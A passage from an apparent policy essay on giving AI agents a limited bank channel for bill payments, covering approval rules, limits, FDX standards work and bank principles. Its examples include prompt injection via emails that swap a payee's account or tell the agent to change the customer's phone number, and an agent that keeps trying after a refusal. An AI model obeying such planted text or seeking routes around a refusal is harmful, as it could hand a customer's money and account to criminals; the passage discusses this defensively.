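The bank checks the signature and the token, then the limits. The account, the action and the payee all match, $110 is below $150, and the month's total would be $55 + $110 = $165. The bank makes the payment, adds it to the log and sends the customer a notification. Nobody has to approve anything. (In Europe, the payment would need an exemption from strong customer authentication.)

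If the connection drops before the agent gets an answer, it can resend the request with the same reference number. The bank recognises the number and returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. An agent might lose its record of the number and generate a new one, so the bank should also ask the customer about any identical payment requested within a few days of the first.

#### A first payment to a new payee

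A week later, a plumber repairs a leak and emails a bill for $240. The agent requests the payment, but the plumber isn't on the list and the amount is above $150. The bank holds the request and shows the customer the agent's name, the payee's name, the last digits of the account, the amount, and a note that she has never paid this account.

She can approve the payment once, approve it and add the plumber to her list, or refuse. Approving it once should be the default, because most people seldom need a plumber. If she is asleep, the request waits for up to a day and then lapses. If hidden text in the email had swapped the plumber's account for a criminal's, a bank that can check names could also warn her that the name and the account don't match.

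The $240 doesn't count towards her $300 monthly limit, because she approved it herself. The limit is meant to restrict what the agent can do alone. If approved payments counted too, one leak would use up most of the allowance and the water bill might go unpaid.

#### An attempt to change the phone number

Now suppose another email contains a warning, written for software to read, that the account will close unless the contact number changes. The agent treats the warning as genuine and sends the bank a request with a new number.

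If a bill-paying agent tries to change a customer's phone number, the bank refuses, whatever her settings, because the agent channel doesn't offer that action. A new number would divert her security codes. The bank tells her what the agent tried to do. A bill-paying agent has no legitimate reason to make this request, so the bank can also suspend its permission until she confirms that she still wants it.

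The bank should give the reason for the refusal in a fixed format, stating that agents can't do this and that the customer can do it herself. A clear answer might discourage the agent from looking for another way in, though Muse kept trying at OCBC. If the agent also has her password, it could turn to the website, where the bank thinks it is dealing with her. The website therefore also needs a strong step-up check for a new phone number, or the channel's limits will achieve little.

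### Allow, ask or refuse

The same reasoning applies to other actions. The bank should allow those that are easy to fix, ask the customer when only she can tell whether a request is correct, and refuse any that would give an agent, or whoever has hijacked it, more power later.

| Request | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the balance of a chosen account | Allow | No money moves, and she chose what to share |
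| Pay a listed company within the limits | Allow | The loss is small and the company can return it |
| Move money to her savings at the same bank | Allow, up to a limit | The money stays hers |
| Move money to her savings at another bank | Ask once, then allow | The bank must first confirm that the account is hers |
| Pay someone new, or above the limit | Ask | Only she knows whether she owes it |
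| Raise the limits or add a payee to the list | Ask, with the bank's own screen | The agent must not widen its own permission |
| Change the phone number, email or password | Refuse | It could hand over the whole account |
| Take out a loan or close the account | Refuse | The harm is large and she rarely needs to do it |

A rough calculation shows why the bank shouldn't ask about everything. Asking is worthwhile if

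p × L × c > h

where p is the chance that the request is wrong, L is the money she couldn't get back, c is the chance that she notices the error when asked, and h is what the interruption costs her. Take invented values of 25 cents for h and 80% for c. If one electricity payment in 10,000 is wrong and she could recover none of the $110, asking saves her less than one cent on average. If one new payee in 200 is wrong, asking about the plumber's $240 saves her 96 cents. The bank should ask only about the plumber.

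But approval fatigue lowers c. If she catches only one error in five, asking about the plumber saves 24 cents, which is no longer worth the interruption. A bank that asks about every electricity bill therefore weakens its protection against fraudulent plumbers.

The refusals are harder on customers who use an agent because they can't use the website themselves. They would need another way to change a phone number, such as calling a staff member who checks their identity.

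The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation* describes two similar grades for European banks, in which the customer either confirms each payment or delegates payments within rules on amount, category or place. Most people probably want to confirm each payment for now. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* reports that one in ten consumers are willing to let an agent complete a purchase alone, and PYMNTS also found that consumers want an agent to ask before it buys. Both surveys were about shopping, and a customer who already pays her electricity bill by direct debit may feel differently about letting an agent pay it.

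### FDX's work on a common design

FDX has come closest to working out a shared agent channel for North America. Its task force on AI agents, set up in late 2025, identified three roles for them. An agent can call a bank's API under the credentials of a company that the bank has registered, manage the customer's consents for her, or log in with her password. In the first role, its requests look the same as an ordinary program's, although a language model decides which data to fetch.

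FDX published a call for input alongside the April brief, under the same title. It asked who should count as a responsible operator, how to limit a permission by time or purpose, when to require a step-up check, and whether FDX should define an "agent-safe" version of its API. FDX received 30 written submissions totaling more than 500 pages, and over 700 people registered for the July webinar.

The submissions agreed on the problems and disagreed on the solutions, according to the webinar's slides, *Agentic AI & Open Finance* (2026). FDX grouped the problems into seven:

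- consent for an agent whose purpose keeps changing
- when a person must take part, and how to record what she agreed to
- risks that one company's agent creates for others
- what happens to the data once a model has processed it
- how to make the official route more attractive than scraping
- whether agents should be able to act on accounts or only read them
- whether an agent needs an identity of its own

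Respondents disagree most clearly about identity. Some think existing contracts and registration are enough, because an agent has no independent standing and its operator answers for it. Others want requests to show which agent acted, to help trace and repair mistakes. The first group is right that payment limits don't depend on an agent's identity, since the limits on the household bills work equally well whether a script or a language model sends the request. But a bank that discovers 300 wrong payments needs to know whether they came from one faulty product before it stops everything the operator runs. An identifier for each product would be enough for that, and individual agents wouldn't need their own.

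Panellists also disagreed about how far to rely on a broad instruction. Ankit Agarwal, of the agent-payments firm Skyfire, called mandates based on a customer's general intent "dubious", because the customer and the agent may come to interpret that intent differently over a long conversation. Nate Soffio, of the identity company Prove, wanted a clear structure at the point when a chat turns into an authorised action. A consent screen with a dollar limit and three named payees would provide that structure.

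FDX plans to use other bodies' standards for agent identity and write only the parts specific to financial data, such as consent, delegation and traceability. Its timetable allowed for a working draft in August or September and formal standards from October, but no agent-safe profile appears to be public yet. FDX's work does not cover who pays for an agent's mistakes, so a bank that adopted all of its standards would still have to settle that in a contract.

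The larger gap is that most North American banks have never built a way for outside firms to act on accounts, apart from individual partnerships. Canada may close this gap first, through regulation. It has named FDX as the technical standards body for its open-banking system, which will start with data sharing. In *Canada gives open banking its rulebook as FDX becomes technical standards authority*, Sandle (2026) expects the system's success to depend partly on the eventual move to "write access", meaning the power to act on accounts. In the UK, the next phase of a data-sharing programme at the regulator, the FCA, will examine what agents need to operate safely, according to its *Mortgages and open finance policy sprint*.

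FDX noted in July that some major AI companies had told their models to refuse to log in to a bank and collect transactions, which left the practice mainly to open-source tools. Meta launched Muse two months later and allowed it to do both.

### The principles of six large banks

In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its New Zealand subsidiary ASB published principles for purchases made by agents and planned to take proposals to policymakers. According to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks want agents to disclose their involvement in a transaction, operators to be more open about how agents make decisions, and customers' data to be protected. They also want consumers and merchants to be free to choose among agents, and different systems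 to work together.

PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) adds that the banks want a record of what the customer asked for, what she authorized, and what happened before and after the payment. This record would cover more than the log in the household-bills example. It would make disputes much easier to settle but also give banks access to their customers' conversations with agents, unless it held only the final instruction.

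The principles cover shopping and don't commit any of the six to opening its accounts to outside agents. Three weeks later, Bank of America said it was limiting outside agents' access. The limits don't strictly contradict the principles, but a customer's freedom to choose an agent is less useful if the agent can't access her money.

Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that financial technology and payment companies were already going ahead without the banks. Earlier in September, EMVCo, which writes the technical rules for card payments, had published a draft framework for agents. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the framework concentrates on cases where a customer's intent "needs to be managed over time", a description that fits a six-month permission to pay bills.

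### Agent access already on offer

Brokers have opened more than banks have.

| Firm | What an outside agent may do | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Trade and make card purchases | Works from a separate account with its own funds and limits, without approval for each transaction |
| Scalable Capital | Place trades | The customer approves each trade, and the agent can't withdraw money |
| Charles Schwab | Connect so that clients can trade through it | Schwab controls the route, and the agent can't move money |
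| JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America | Read balances | Only through connections the bank has authorised |

According to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets agents manage portfolios, put idle cash to use and trade. All these firms accept that an agent may lose a customer's money in the market, but Schwab and Scalable Capital at least don't allow the transfers a thief would want.

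Robinhood's separate account is the easiest idea for a bank to copy. A customer could open a second account for bills, move $300 into it each month and give the agent access to nothing else. Without an overdraft, the loss couldn't exceed the balance even if every other control failed. The agent would still need its own login or token, because the customer's password would open her other accounts too.

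A bank's own agent, such as JPMorgan's Smart Cash or Schwab's Charley, doesn't have to prove its identity to the bank, and the bank can record the customer's instruction as well as the payment. This removes much of the reason for a separate channel, though the limits and step-up checks are still useful.

Crone, an analyst quoted in American Banker, thinks banks should give language models the access they give aggregators, because "the one who enrolls is the one who controls". Hawkins, another analyst quoted there, warned that agents at firms like Coinbase could draw deposits away from banks. If they are right, a bank might gain from opening a channel even if some money leaves through it, because the customer would otherwise manage her money somewhere else.

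### Objections

#### The channel may be too narrow or too expensive

A bank could open a channel that lets agents read a balance and little else, then use it to justify blocking all other access. FDX warned in April that agents may go back to using customers' passwords if the API can't accommodate what they need.

OpenAI uses open banking tokens to read balances, but its cloud browser still logs in as the customer for other tasks. Europe addressed this kind of gap by requiring banks' open banking interfaces to work as well as their customer pages. A similar test for agents could measure the share of customers' desired tasks that the channel can complete. A channel that only reads balances would fail for anyone who wants bills paid, but adding household bill payments would let it pass for many customers.

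Fees, like narrow permissions, can push agents back to the website, although operators can afford to pay something because an API takes less computing. A browser agent needs a language model to interpret each page, and a payment may take a dozen steps, whereas an API needs one or two requests. Suppose paying a bill costs the operator 12 cents in computing through the website and 2 cents through the API. The operator would save money at any fee below 10 cents, but a higher fee would give it a reason to return to the website. A bank that wants agents off its website should therefore charge less than the operator saves, even if the fee doesn't cover the bank's own costs.

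#### Small banks may not be able to afford it

Many small banks don't even have an interface for sharing data, and one that can make payments is harder to build. A panellist at the July webinar asked what would happen to services that weren't ready to build infrastructure for agents, which could take a lot of time and money.

Many small US banks rent their online banking software from a few suppliers, so a supplier could build a channel once for hundreds of them. Each bank would still have to decide which operators to admit. A shared list of approved operators would be more useful to a credit union than to JPMorgan.

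A small bank could also start without an API if, like Wells Fargo, it already offers separate logins for delegates. It could let a customer create one for her agent, with a $300 limit and no access to settings. The bank could then use its existing features to distinguish the agent from the customer, log the agent's actions and revoke its access. The agent would still work through web pages and make mistakes as often, but these restrictions would make the mistakes less costly.

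#### Some customers will go on sharing passwords

Customers will keep sharing their passwords with agents after banks open a separate channel, just as many still share passwords with budgeting apps years after tokens became available. Some may have stayed with a password connection because it worked, even where their bank offers an interface.

The channel is useful even if only some customers switch to it. Each customer who switches no longer needs to leave a password with an operator, and thieves' agents stand out more among those left on the website. Banks can speed up the switch by making the channel easier to use than the website. If an agent can pay an approved bill overnight through the channel but has to wait for a code on the website, its owner has a reason to switch. Customers who run open-source agents on their own computers will be the slowest to switch, unless the bank lets them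 register their own keys.

#### The bank would write the rules for its rivals

The hardest objection to answer is that a bank that runs Smart Cash would also decide whether Muse may move a customer's idle money to a competitor, and it could present any refusal as a security measure. Banks remember the last time outsiders came between them and their customers. Hedges recounts how PayPal and later payment apps took over people's everyday payments, and how banks responded with shared services such as Zelle.

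Open banking offers partial remedies. FDX's voting rules prevent banks from passing a standard without support from the firms that use their data, though no such rule governs an individual bank's list of approved operators. The EU's new payment rules list obstacles that banks may not put in the way of licensed firms. A similar rule for agents could require each bank to publish its criteria for approving operators, apply the same transfer limits to its own assistant as to outside agents, and let rejected operators appeal to someone outside the bank.

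Regulation can also fail by not opening up access to financial data. Nolan (2026) argues in *AI's Back Door to Finance* that Europe is abandoning plans to do so just as AI arrives, and that American technology giants could benefit most. That is plausible, because without a general right of access, an operator needs either the size to negotiate with each bank or enough customers willing to share their passwords, and a small European rival to Muse would have neither.

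The log would let a regulator check whether a bank's rules were fair. It would record every request, the decision and the rule behind it, so the regulator could compare how often the bank stopped outside agents and its own assistant from moving a customer's money to her own savings account elsewhere. If the bank's assistant never offers that transfer, the regulator should ask why.
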